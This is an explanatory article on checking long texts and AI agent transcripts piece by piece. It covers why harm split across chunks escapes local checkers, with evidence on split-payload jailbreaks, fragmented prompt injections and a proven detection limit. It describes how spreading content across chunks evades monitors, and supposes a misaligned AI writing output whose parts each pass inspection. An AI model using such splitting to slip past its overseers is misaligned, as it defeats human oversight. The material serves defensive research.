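# Harmful content split across chunks, and how oversight that checks long texts piece by piece can catch it

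## What is decomposed oversight, and what does it mean to split content across chunks?

Decomposed oversight means judging a long text by checking its pieces separately and combining the results. The text may be a document someone gives an AI system, a transcript of what the system did, or something the system wrote. The pieces are called chunks, and a person or model that judges one chunk without seeing the others is called a local checker. Companies that run AI systems use such checks to look for forbidden requests and hidden instructions. AI alignment researchers, who study how to get AI systems to do what people intend, have proposed more elaborate versions for supervising work too large for one person to judge.

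Judging chunks separately makes decomposed oversight useful, but this can also cause it to miss content that is harmful only when its parts are read together. Such content is called locally benign if every chunk is harmless when judged alone.

### Why anyone checks in pieces

Many checkers cannot take in a long text. A language model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words), and its context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documents a small model that screens prompts for attempts to override another model's instructions. Its window is 512 tokens, less than a page of ordinary prose, so Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* describes a text checker that accepts up to 10,000 characters by default, and advises splitting longer texts as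 needed.

Larger models have far larger context windows, but the texts to be checked have also grown longer. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, 2026) reports that transcripts of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software over many steps, often exceed 500,000 tokens.

Oversight is also costly. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the company's classifiers, which screen the inputs and outputs of its Claude models, raised computing costs by 23.7%. Human reviewers' time is even scarcer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) calls it impractical for people to review traffic that no classifier has flagged at the scale of modern deployments, and adds that such review may raise privacy concerns.

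The most interesting reason is that models often judge short passages better. Martin and Roger took transcripts in which a coding agent maliciously disables a firewall and placed 800,000 tokens of harmless activity in front of them. Three frontier models of early 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times more often than in the original transcripts. Length can hurt performance on other tasks too. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), five models lost between 13.9% and 85% of their performance on mathematics, question answering and coding as the input grew, even when they could retrieve every relevant fact from it. But when Xu (2026) compared seven monitors on short and long sessions in *The Oversight Gap*, only two got worse, falling from near-perfect to close to chance.

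This evidence gives only limited support for splitting up transcripts. Martin and Roger tested dangerous actions that occupy a short stretch of the transcript, so a short passage could give a checker everything it needed. They note that attacks spread over the whole context could be harder to detect. A short passage might be easier to read but still not contain enough information to identify that kind of harm.

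### The checking pipeline

A piecewise check usually runs in four steps.

1. Software cuts the text. It may cut at a fixed length, such as 512 tokens, or at a natural unit such as a page, a message or a single action by an agent.
2. A local checker receives each chunk with an instruction about what to look for, and returns a verdict (harmful or not) or a score.
3. An aggregation rule turns the chunk verdicts into a verdict on the whole. The simplest is alarm-if-any, which flags the whole text when at least one chunk is flagged. Meta's advice to scan segments for violations "anywhere in the longer prompts" amounts to this rule. Other rules count the flags or average the scores.
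4. The system escalates what it has flagged to a stronger model or to a person.

Anthropic describes a working version of the escalation step. A classifier that needs very little compute screens every exchange between user and model by reading the Claude model's internal activity as it works. Suspicious exchanges go on to a more powerful check that uses more compute. The classifier can raise more false alarms because a flag at the first stage leads to a second check, not a refusal. The system adds roughly 1% to computing costs. However, the stronger check only receives exchanges that the classifier flags, so if a pipeline escalates on chunk flags alone, a text with no suspicious chunk never reaches the reviewer best able to understand it.

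Very long material produces too many verdicts for one reader, so the pipeline becomes a tree. Only the checkers at the bottom need to read the original text, and they write short reports on it. Overseers one level up read several of these reports and write their own. This repeats until one person or model at the top has a single page to read.

Sumers and colleagues built a two-level tree to monitor Claude's ability to operate a computer. One model call condenses each interaction into a few hundred tokens, and another reads hundreds of these condensed records, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern. This is a form of recursive summarisation, which has its own section below. The report cites particular interactions so that a human reviewer can check them. They wanted reports rather than bare scores because of a case of locally benign harm. A request to click a button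 on a website may be a routine software test or part of a scheme to defraud advertisers, and a score for that single request does not distinguish the two.

### Where the idea comes from

The tree comes from a proposal for training AI systems. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) asked how people could provide a training signal for tasks that no single human can perform or judge, such as designing a transit system. In their method, iterated amplification, a human expert uses several copies of the current AI system as assistants. The expert breaks a question into subquestions, the copies answer them, and the expert combines the answers. The AI system then learns to predict the team's answers. In the next round, the expert works with copies of the improved system, so the team can answer somewhat harder questions.

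The proposal covers long documents from the start. The paper's example is a question about a hundred-page design document, namely what the largest risks are in carrying out the design. The expert looks only at small parts of the document as needed, in the hope of reaching subquestions that each depend on isolated facts.

Much depends on that hope. Christiano and colleagues tested the training method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, with a hand-written program doing the decomposing in place of a human. The method learned the tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than training on the correct answers. The paper acknowledges that the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The argument that they can rests on an analogy with human organisations, which often outperform individuals even though their members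 have conflicting interests. Copies of one system that all train only to solve the problem at hand should be easier to coordinate. But this argument applies only to the copies reading a document. The document's author may have different interests, such as wanting a certain passage to go unnoticed.

Ought, a research organisation, studied the same question under the name factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines the project as solving difficult problems through small, mostly context-free contributions from agents "who don't know the big picture". In its thought experiment, you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes. If each copy has 100 assistants of its own, the second layer contains 10,000 workers, none of whom works for more than 15 minutes. The question is what such a team could and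 could not do. By its *Progress update* (July 2018), Ought had released two software prototypes for experiments. A later tutorial, also called *Factored Cognition*, connects the idea to oversight by arguing that if people can understand how a task breaks down, they can supervise the steps of the reasoning and not only the final result.

Most deployed pipelines are cruder than either proposal. In iterated amplification, a human decides what to ask next and can choose which parts of the document to look at. A pipeline that splits text every 512 tokens has no such step, so a finding in one chunk never leads anyone to look at another.

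### A running example

Imagine a reviewer checking a 100-page planning report for a new hospital, one page at a time. Each page is a chunk. The hospital's safety rules require an independent inspector to test the brakes of every lift before it carries people.

According to chunk 12 of the report, no lift may enter passenger service until an independent inspector has tested its brakes, but lifts in trial operation are exempt. The exemption looks ordinary because a reader will assume that lifts on trial run empty. According to chunk 87, every lift will stay in trial operation for its first year as an added precaution, open to staff and visitors, so that engineers can observe it under normal load. Read alone, chunk 87 looks more careful than the rules require.

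Together, the clauses remove the requirement, so every lift in the building will carry people for a year with untested brakes. The other 98 pages are unremarkable, and no page contains a sentence that a competent checker who sees only that page should object to.

### Accident, design and the three possible authors

Content can be split this way by accident or on purpose. One engineer may have written chunk 12 in March and another chunk 87 in June, both with good intentions, and the passages happened to fall on different pages. Checking each chunk separately misses the connection between related passages in different chunks, even when nobody meant to hide it. Alternatively, someone who wanted to skip the brake tests may have deliberately put the definition of trial operation where the reviewer of the rule would not see it.

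Accidental and deliberate splits can produce identical text and identical verdicts from the local checkers. A defender can estimate how common accidental splits are from a sample of ordinary documents, and can repair some of them by cutting the text in a different place. But an author who knows how the checker cuts the text can space the passages so that they land in different chunks. A low miss rate on ordinary reports is therefore weak evidence about reports whose author is trying to evade the checker.

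Three kinds of author could have a motive to split harmful content across chunks. The first is an outsider, who may write a web page, email or file containing instructions that the system's operator never gave, which an AI system later reads. The model card for Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* treats such third-party content as the riskiest part of a system's input and recommends filtering it more strictly than what users type.

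A split-payload jailbreak is an attempt to get help that a model is supposed to refuse by dividing the request into parts that look harmless separately and leaving the model to put them together. Multi-part instructions are instructions for one task that arrive in several messages or passages and make full sense only in combination. They are a normal way to work, so a checker cannot treat every divided request as suspect. In adversarial testing, Anthropic found that its earlier classifiers remained vulnerable to "reconstruction attacks", which break harmful information into benign-looking segments and reassemble it. These attacks can also degrade the model's answers. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the model's score fell from 74% to as low as 32% under some of the jailbreak methods that Anthropic examined, although the loss varied considerably between methods. Anthropic responded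 in part by judging inputs and outputs together. A classifier that sees both sides of an exchange cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in tests with human attackers, but used 50% more compute.

The remaining author is the AI system whose own output is under review. A misaligned system, one with aims its developers did not intend, might write a report or a body of code in which every part passes inspection but the whole is harmful. Unlike the other two authors, it writes all the chunks itself as part of its normal work. Assembly, the point where separate pieces become something that can be read, run or acted on, also comes later. The AI system usually joins the pieces of an outsider's document or a user's request itself, but the harm from its own output may arrive only when a person runs the code or follows the plan.

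### How to measure a checker

Suppose a checker reads 1,000 harmless reports and 10 harmful ones. It flags 8 of the harmful reports, so its recall, the share of harmful cases that it flags, is 80%. It also flags 50 of the harmless ones, which is a false-positive rate of 5%. Even with these respectable rates, 50 of its 58 alarms are false, so whoever handles the escalations will spend most of their time on harmless reports.

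Chunking makes this worse under the alarm-if-any rule, because a harmless report has to pass every check. If a local checker wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, a harmless 100-chunk report passes with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the other 63% of harmless reports set off an alarm. Reducing that to about 5% requires a checker that wrongly flags only one harmless chunk in 2,000, or 0.05%. The share of false alarms would be somewhat lower if errors clustered in the same reports. Such low error rates are achievable in some settings. Anthropic reports that its newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic. But the usual way to reach such rates is to require stronger evidence before the checker raises an alarm, which also makes it miss faint hints.

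The alarm threshold, the score above which a checker raises an alarm, can be adjusted, so researchers also want a measure that does not depend on it. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a checker scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Suppose two harmful reports score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless reports score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful report scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless report, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A checker that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The AUROC in this example is the same whether the threshold is 0.7, which catches one harmful report with no false alarms, or 0.35, which catches both but wrongly flags one harmless report.

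All of these figures depend on what counts as a case. A local checker could flag every harmful chunk in a test set, for a recall of 100%, and still miss every report like the hospital one, in which no chunk is harmful, for a recall of zero on those reports.

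## Why can every piece be harmless when the whole is not?

Harm is often a property of a whole text. Let the function H take all the chunks in order and return 1 if the whole text is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. A local checker applies a different function, h, to one chunk at a time. Piecewise checking can be exact only if some aggregation rule can compute the value of H from the list of h verdicts.

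Sometimes a simple rule is enough, such as alarm-if-any, which flags a text when the local checker flags at least one chunk. For example, a publisher who wants no swear words in a children's book can search each page separately, because the book contains a swear word exactly when at least one page does. In general, this rule gives the right answer on every text if and only if the harmful texts are exactly those in which the local checker finds at least one harmful chunk.

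No aggregation rule can work if two texts receive the same verdict on every chunk but only one of them is harmful. In a second version of the hospital report, for example, chunk 87 could require every lift to stay empty during its year of trial operation. This version is safe because nobody rides in an untested lift. A local checker passes all 100 pages of both reports, so any aggregation rule, however it counts or weights the verdicts, gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one. If no such pair of texts exists, then a working rule does exist, even if it is only an enormous table with the right answer for every possible list of verdicts.

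### Five kinds of dependence

At least five kinds of dependence between chunks can produce such a pair.

The simplest reason is conjunction, where two chunks are fine separately but not together. One page of a wedding plan has a string quartet playing in the garden at three o'clock, and another has the gardener mowing the lawn at the same time. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two AI agents may be able to reach a forbidden capability by pooling their capabilities, even if neither can reach it alone. In the smallest example, one agent has capability A, the other has B, and A and B together give the forbidden C. This can't happen if every link runs from one capability to one other, because any chain of links to C would start from a single capability, and an agent with that capability could reach C alone. A risk model that only draws arrows between pairs of capabilities will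 therefore miss the problem. The theorem shows that checking components separately doesn't guarantee that the system is safe, but it doesn't show how often real components combine in this way.

The order of the chunks can also matter. If a recipe says to ice a cake before baking it, the icing melts in the oven, even though each step reads the same as in the correct recipe. Alarm-if-any, counting flags and averaging scores all ignore the order of the verdicts, so they give both recipes the same result.

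In a third kind, a text defines a term in one place and uses it in another. For example, a library's rules say it lends books for ten days, but an earlier page defines a day as one when the library is open, and it opens only on Saturdays. Borrowers can therefore keep their books for about ten weeks. The hospital report is another example, because chunk 87 determines what "trial operation" means in chunk 12.

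Accumulation past a threshold is different because no particular chunk is responsible. Forty items of 700 grams each make a 28-kilogram suitcase, which is too heavy for an airline with a 23-kilogram limit. Taking out any eight of them would bring it under the limit.

The last kind is omission. A walking guide describes a desert route over twenty pages and never mentions that it has no water. The omission doesn't make any single page harmful, since the warning could be on any of the other nineteen. True statements can mislead a reader in the same way, as a later section on fact-checking describes.

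Some of these cases become easy if local checkers report more than "harmful" or "harmless". They could report the weight of each item, and the aggregation rule could add up the weights. They could also report whether each page warns about water, and the rule could raise an alarm if none does. But whoever designs the check has to know in advance what to ask, and few people would think to ask whether each page of a planning report changes the meaning of "trial operation".

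Comparing chunks directly avoids that problem but requires more reading. A 100-page report contains 4,950 pairs of pages, and one of those pairs removes the brake tests. If the harm appears only when three pages are read together, there are 161,700 combinations to read.

### The extreme case: secret sharing

In the examples so far, an unusually suspicious reader might sense something wrong from one chunk. Cryptography can split a secret so that one chunk reveals nothing about it. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide data into n pieces so that any k of them recover it, while k − 1 of them leave every possible value equally likely. Shamir intended the method to protect secrets. In one of his examples, a company requires at least three executives to approve each cheque. Each executive carries a card with one piece of the company's signature key, so a dishonest one needs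 two accomplices to forge a signature.

The smallest example splits a one-bit secret, say 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "harmless", into two pieces, called shares. The first share is a random bit, chosen by a fair coin flip. The second share is the exclusive-or of the first share and the secret, which is 0 if the two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. The first share and the secret can each be 0 or 1, so there are four cases.

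| Secret | First share (random bit) | Second share | Exclusive-or of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first share is a coin flip, independent of the secret. The second share copies the coin if the secret is 0 and reverses it if the secret is 1. Reversing a fair coin gives another fair coin, so the second share is equally likely to be 0 or 1 either way. A checker who thought there was a 10% chance of harm before seeing either share should still think 10% after seeing one, however clever the checker is. But someone who holds both shares can work out the secret with certainty, because the shares match when it is 0 and differ when it is 1.

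The proof covers only what one share reveals, so the verdicts together can still contain information that no single verdict does. Suppose each local checker flags its share if it is a 1. Alarm-if-any would then catch every harmful case, but it would also flag half of the harmless ones (the second row of the table). A rule that raises an alarm when exactly one checker flags its share would be right every time. But that rule is the same exclusive-or that combines the shares, so its designer would have to know how the author had divided the secret. The designer would also need local checkers that flag a 1, although a 1 is no more suspicious than a 0.

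Shamir's own method uses polynomials and works for any k and n. For k = 2, the polynomial is a straight line. If the secret is 3 and the randomly chosen slope is 5, the line is q(x) = 3 + 5x. All arithmetic is modulo 7, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 7. The first piece is q(1) = 8, which becomes 1, and the second is q(2) = 13, which becomes 6. Someone with only the first piece knows that the secret plus the slope is 1 modulo 7. Each of the seven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so the piece rules out no secret. With both pieces, the slope must be 6 − 1 = 5, and the secret is 1 − 5 = −4, which is 3 modulo 7.

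With secret sharing, a text can be split so that no part carries any information about the whole, so no improvement in local checkers could make piecewise checking work for every text. But secret shares look like random noise, which ordinary documents rarely contain pages of. A checker that can't tell what a share means can still detect that it's unreadable and block it. The hospital report is in one way more worrying, because its pages look entirely normal, even though they hide less.

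### Secrets that appear when documents are combined

People who handle government secrets faced this problem long before it arose in AI systems. In the United States, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified. Section 1.7(e) also allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that no item reveals on its own. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the same rule from an earlier order and reports that the US Navy told its classifiers to pay more attention to such compilations.

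*Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter that closely follows a 1992 article, defends the opposite view, the "keystone principle". This principle holds that however classified information is divided, at least one part must itself be classified. On this view, if every part really is unclassified, putting the parts together can't reveal a secret.

The damage from a conjunction can be greater than the sum of the damage from its items. The quartet alone does no damage to the wedding, and neither does the lawnmower, but the two at once do. One argument for the principle fails because it assumes that the damage from a collection is always that sum. Releasing an unclassified item does no damage to national security, by definition, so on this argument releasing any number of them does none either.

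The chapter's practical argument is better. An adversary who can obtain each item can also assemble them, so classifying only the compilation protects very little. If a compilation reveals a secret, the mistake was to leave all of its parts unclassified, and the remedy is to classify one or more of them. The US Atomic Energy Commission gave similar advice in 1959 about production and shipping records. One record reveals a trivial quantity but many together reveal an important total, so the commission wanted enough of the records classified that nobody could work out the total from the rest.

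This remedy gives up local checking, however. The chapter tells classifiers to assume that whoever receives an item is an expert who knows all the related unclassified information, so they have to judge the item together with that information. The chapter also notes that the US Department of Energy does not mark some kinds of nuclear information paragraph by paragraph, partly because the right label for a paragraph depends on the other paragraphs in the document. So the keystone principle can hold as a labelling rule, though it restricts some items that are harmless alone. That doesn't mean a reader who sees only one item can recognise the keystone.

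These rules are especially hard to apply when information accumulates. In a hypothetical case that the chapter cites, the location of one American missile silo is unclassified, but the locations of all 500 together are classified. Nobody has settled whether a list of 23 locations, or of 499, is classified.

A newspaper reporter once asked the US Army for the ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. An army regulation described the ratings of single units as unclassified. A district court ordered the Army to release the list, and observed that people could get round any rule about compilations by asking for one unit at a time. In 1982 an appeal court reversed the decision. It deferred to the Army's claim that the ratings had always been secret, and also accepted that the full list was more sensitive than its individual entries. But the district court had found a real weakness, because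 an official who answers each request separately never sees the full list.

### Pictures and captions

A hateful meme combines only two chunks, a picture and a caption, and each can be harmless alone. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) gives the example of the caption "love the way you smell today", which becomes an insult when the picture shows a skunk.

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020), from Facebook AI, presents a dataset built around this effect. It matches every hateful meme with a "benign confounder", a version made harmless by a different picture or caption, like the twin texts at the start of this section. If a hateful meme and a harmless one share a caption, a checker that reads only captions has to give both the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong. The same is true of a checker that sees only pictures when two memes share a picture.

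The designers also chose the mix of examples to make the test hard. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) reports that 40% are memes whose hatefulness depends on both parts, 10% are hateful from one part alone, 40% are benign confounders and 10% are random harmless memes. These proportions therefore don't show that four-fifths of hateful memes in the world are harmless in each part.

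At first the test was hard even for models that saw both parts. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020), which describes the entry that came third among 3,173 participants, reports that the best earlier methods scored 64.73%, well below humans. In *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025), models given both picture and text consistently beat models given only one, on this dataset and two others. But one version that received only the image did much better than one that received only the text, probably because the caption is printed on the image, so the model could partly read the text too.

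A checker that sees only the image or only the text fails on the confounders however good it is, but one that sees both still has to understand how they relate. Guo, Zhang and Zeng (2026), in *GatedCLIP*, trained a small add-on for CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and reached an AUROC of 0.66 on Hateful Memes. Plain CLIP scored 0.49, about the same as guessing. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested leading general-purpose models on the image and text of 354 memes from another dataset, without training them for the task. Several struggled, and one, Kimi K2.6, did only slightly better than chance. Specialised methods continue to improve, and *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) claims the best detection results yet on three public benchmarks.

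### Software flaws and the code around them

Ordinary software isn't written to fool local checkers, so it gives a better idea of how often context normally matters. Programmers divide software into functions, short units that call one another, and many researchers have trained models to judge whether a function contains a security flaw by looking at that function alone. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers from leading venues on using machine learning to detect such flaws and found that 88% defined the task as judging single functions.

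They then tested whether the question can be answered. They drew 100 functions labelled "vulnerable" from each of three popular datasets, and two security researchers spent more than 150 hours examining them. Only 151 of the 300 functions were the real source of a flaw, and in all 151 cases, confirming the flaw required information from outside the function.

In one example, a function divides a size by the number of parts its caller requests, so the program crashes if a caller requests zero parts. This can happen unless every caller rules out zero first, and the callers are elsewhere in the program. Across the datasets, 43% to 52% of cases depended on what some other function does, and 40% to 47% depended on the values that callers pass in. A few depended on global settings, type declarations or the computer running the program.

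The researchers also took 90 functions labelled "secure" and tried to imagine a context in which each would be dangerous. They succeeded for 82. So a flawed function and a safe one may differ only in the code around them. The sample is mostly C code, and the judgement about context is partly subjective, although the two researchers agreed in 98% of cases.

Models score well on these datasets even though single functions contain so little of the answer. To find out why, Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only how often each word appears. On one dataset, its F1 score (which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct) was 86%, against 96% for the best published method. On another it got 62% against 68%, and on the third only 11% against 48%. So on two of the three datasets, a checker can score well by learning wording that happens to correlate with the labels,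 without finding any flaws.

Newer tests remove some of these clues by pairing each vulnerable function with its repaired version. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) reports that every model, from one with 4 billion parameters to GPT-4.1-mini, scored between 49% and 54% on one such test. On two others, frontier models came within four to six points of much smaller ones. Missing context may be part of the reason. Another reason is that models tend to give the same answer for both functions in a pair.

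### Does harm usually leave a trace?

Secret shares and confounders are artificial, and one could object that most real harm leaves some trace in at least one piece. Someone who spreads a harmful plan over many pages will probably leave an odd phrase or an unexplained request on one of them, and that may be enough for a good local checker to catch the plan.

In *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, Hu and Wang (2026) used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents encounter hidden instructions while they work. They split attacks into fragments and ran the benchmark's own detector on each fragment separately. With plain splitting, the detector's AUROC was still 0.82 to 0.84. It fell to about 0.50, which is chance level, when they removed the remaining clues so that every fragment was harmless on its own and looked like ordinary tool output. Since the attacks were split in both cases,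 the detector failed because the clues were gone. These experiments mostly used three fragments that formed a computer program when joined. Hu and Wang leave open whether harmful instructions in everyday language could be hidden as thoroughly.

The objection is strongest when the harm needs an ingredient that has no innocent use. Cutting the text between sentences leaves that ingredient whole in some chunk, where a local checker can find it. The objection is also plausible when writers aren't trying to hide anything, since they have no reason to remove the clues. Alarm-if-any may work well in these cases.

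However, a trace is only useful if it is rarer in harmless texts. An unguarded division is a trace of a possible crash, and chunk 12 of the hospital report contains a trace too, because it exempts some lifts from a safety rule. But a checker that flagged every function that could be dangerous in some surroundings would have flagged 82 of the 90 "secure" functions that Risse and colleagues examined. Planning reports are likewise full of exemptions, nearly all of them sensible. The next section derives an exact mathematical limit on how much a local checker can gain from such faint differences.

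A local test may also score well by detecting something other than harm. On R-Judge, a set of records of AI agents' behaviour, Hu and Wang built a classifier that used only the length of each record. It reached an AUROC of 0.940, almost as good as a classifier that used the content, but fell to chance when harmful and harmless records had the same length.

Splitting only means that the harmful content lies in more than one chunk, so it is different from local benignness. Local benignness also depends on where the cuts fall and what the checker knows, so Hu and Wang define it relative to a view, the part or form of the material that a checker sees. The hospital report is locally benign when a reviewer checks it page by page, but not if the reviewer sees chunks 12 and 87 together. An inspector who already knew that this hospital lets visitors ride in its trial lifts would object to chunk 12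 on its own.

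## How much can a checker that sees one piece at a time detect?

Pages from harmful reports may differ slightly from pages from harmless ones, for example by containing exemptions a little more often. A local checker can use such a difference, but Hu and Wang prove an exact limit on how much any local checker, however capable, can gain from it.

### The bound

The limit depends on how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose every page of a planning report is one of three sorts, which occur at these rates:

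| Sort of page | In harmless reports | In harmful reports | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 85% | −5 |
| Contains an exemption | 8% | 10% | +2 |
| Contains an unexplained instruction | 2% | 5% | +3 |

The total variation distance between the two columns is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. Here that event is "the page isn't ordinary", which has a probability of 15% in harmful reports and 10% in harmless ones, so the distance is 0.05. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

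Now take any checker that sees one page, and measure its recall and false-positive rate on pages instead of whole reports. If it flags both unusual sorts of page, the gap between the two rates is 5 points. If it flags only unexplained instructions, the gap is 3 points, and if it flags everything, the gap is zero. Hu and Wang's proposition is that for any checker that sees a single chunk,

recall − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance.

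To prove this, let p(x) be the probability of chunk x in harmless texts and q(x) its probability in harmful ones. The checker, which may behave randomly, flags x with probability f(x). Its recall is the sum of f(x)q(x) over all possible chunks, and its false-positive rate is the sum of f(x)p(x), so the gap between them is the sum of f(x)[q(x) − p(x)]. This sum is largest if the checker always flags chunks that are more probable in harmful texts and never flags the others. It then equals the total amount by which q exceeds p, which is the total variation distance.

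The proof also shows that a checker reaches the limit if it knows both distributions and flags exactly the chunks with q(x) > p(x). Xu proves the same result for balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful cases flagged and the share of harmless cases passed. Balanced accuracy can be at most 1/2 plus half the distance, which is 52.5% in the example, compared with 50% for guessing. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), which is about detecting AI-generated images, traces the inequality to Le Cam's lemma, a classical result in statistics.

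The distance, d, also limits AUROC. At any false-positive rate u, recall can't exceed u + d or 1, whichever is smaller. The area under that limit is 1/2 + d − d²/2, so no checker's AUROC can be higher. For the three sorts of page, the maximum is about 0.55. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applied this formula to detectors of AI-written text and showed that some detectors reach this limit exactly.

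The formula gives the minimum distance for a given AUROC. An AUROC of 0.82, for example, is only possible if the distance is at least 0.4, which proves that the chunks differ. But an AUROC near 0.5 doesn't prove that they are the same, because another checker might find a difference that this one missed, as happened in one of Hu and Wang's own tests.

### Why a stronger model does not help

The proof represents the checker only as a function f, which can be any function. A better model may have a better f and so get closer to the limit, but the limit itself depends only on the two distributions. If those distributions are identical, even the best model does no better than chance.

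This assumes the checker's knowledge is general. A model that knows a lot about lifts is still covered, because that knowledge only affects how it judges a chunk. But an inspector who already knows about this hospital's trial lifts effectively sees more than the chunk, and the distance between harmless and harmful cases may be much greater in that larger view.

Nobody knows the distance for real text, so Xu constructed cases where it is known exactly. In these cases, an assistant answers a user's request for a personal detail, and a monitor judges whether the answer belongs to that user or leaked from someone else's records. When a fair coin flip determines which of two equally plausible values belongs to the user, correct answers and leaks have identical distributions, so the distance is 0. Xu then made some leaks obvious by using the wrong kind of value, such as a blood type for a delivery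 address. The distance then equals the share of leaks that are obvious.

Xu tested nine models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. At distance 0, they all scored about 50%, which is chance and the best possible result at that distance. At distance 1, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. Xu also gave seven of the models a version of the test with one extra sentence telling them to check whether the value was the right kind for the request. Their average at distance 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, but they stayed at chance at distance 0.

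A local checker can fail in two ways, which need different remedies. It can miss evidence that is in the chunk, in which case better instructions can help, and a better model might too. Xu found no sign that more capable models did better, although nine models are too few to reveal anything except a large effect. The checker can also fail because the evidence isn't in the chunk, and then neither better instructions nor a better model will help.

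A defender can't count on the checker to flag cases it can't verify. Xu gave the models that option, and they chose it in only 12.6% of the cases that were provably impossible to decide. The models also erred in opposite directions. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the correct answers.

*SwarmReconGuard* (2026) states the same limit for a different problem, in which many AI agents each send innocent-looking requests to a web service and together map what it contains. According to the paper, a defender can look for a difference in the traffic it already sees, obtain more context (for example, by requiring stronger authorisation), reveal less, or accept that some information will leak. A better detector helps only with the first option, and only if such a difference exists.

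### Many chances to raise an alarm

A checker that is weak on each chunk might still catch the whole text, because it gets many attempts and, under alarm-if-any, needs to flag only one chunk.

Suppose a text has K chunks. The local checker wrongly flags a harmless chunk with probability a, and the distance between harmless and harmful chunks is at most e at every position. By the bound, the checker flags any given chunk of a harmful text with probability at most a + e. The probability of at least one alarm is at most the sum of the probabilities for each chunk (the union bound), so the checker raises an alarm on a harmful text with probability at most K(a + e).

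For a text of 20 chunks with a = 0.001 and e = 0.005, the limit is 20 × (0.001 + 0.005) = 0.12. Alarm-if-any therefore catches at most 12% of these harmful texts, while wrongly flagging up to 2% of harmless ones. This limit holds whether or not the flags are independent, but if they are, the highest possible recall is slightly lower, at 11.3%.

The defender can raise the limit on recall by making the local checker more sensitive. With a = 0.01 the limit rises to 30%, but the alarm-if-any rule may then flag up to 20% of harmless texts. Hu and Wang conclude that when the local evidence is weak, this rule improves detection mainly by allowing more false alarms.

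A longer text can help only if the evidence is spread through it. If all 100 pages of a harmful report have a distance of 0.005 from harmless pages, the limit is 60%. In the hospital report, however, 98 of the pages are unremarkable. If those pages have a distance of 0 and the other two have a distance of 0.005, the limit is 100 × 0.001 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.11, or 11%. Alarm-if-any is almost useless in this case. If the flags are independent, it catches at most 10.4% of reports like this one and wrongly flags 9.5% of harmless ones.

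The K(a + e) limit restricts the chance of an alarm, so it is weak when false alarms are common. In the secret-sharing example, alarm-if-any caught every harmful case even though the distance for each share was 0. Each checker flagged half of all shares, so a = 0.5, and for two shares K(a + e) is 1, which is no restriction.

The limit also applies only to rules that raise an alarm if any single piece is flagged. Rules that judge pieces jointly can do better, because pieces that look ordinary one at a time can be very unusual as a set. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) calculates how the best possible AUROC rises with the number of samples judged together.

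The value of e in these calculations is an assumption. Researchers can show that two kinds of text differ by building a detector that separates them. If they fail to build one, the texts may still differ in a way nobody has thought to measure.

### Scores that measure something other than harm

Total variation distance counts every difference between harmless and harmful chunks, including those unrelated to harm. If the harmful examples in a benchmark happen to be longer, a checker can score well by measuring length, as Hu and Wang's length-only classifier did on R-Judge.

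*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) collected 569 records of AI agents at work, averaging 206 words, and had people label each one safe or unsafe. The length-only classifier reached an AUROC of 0.940 overall and still reached 0.895 on types of application that were missing from its training data. Part of the reason may be that 414 of the records come from a single earlier benchmark, so the safe and unsafe records might follow different templates. Language models that read the records did worse, though Yuan and colleagues used a different measure. Only one of the eleven models they tested, GPT-4o, clearly beat random guessing.

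Text length is an unreliable sign of harm because whoever writes the harmful text can make it longer or shorter. Hu and Wang also tested a monitor with a broader view. Its AUROC fell from 0.775 to 0.671 when they matched the lengths of harmful and harmless records. They call the remaining advantage borderline and base their main argument on other tests.

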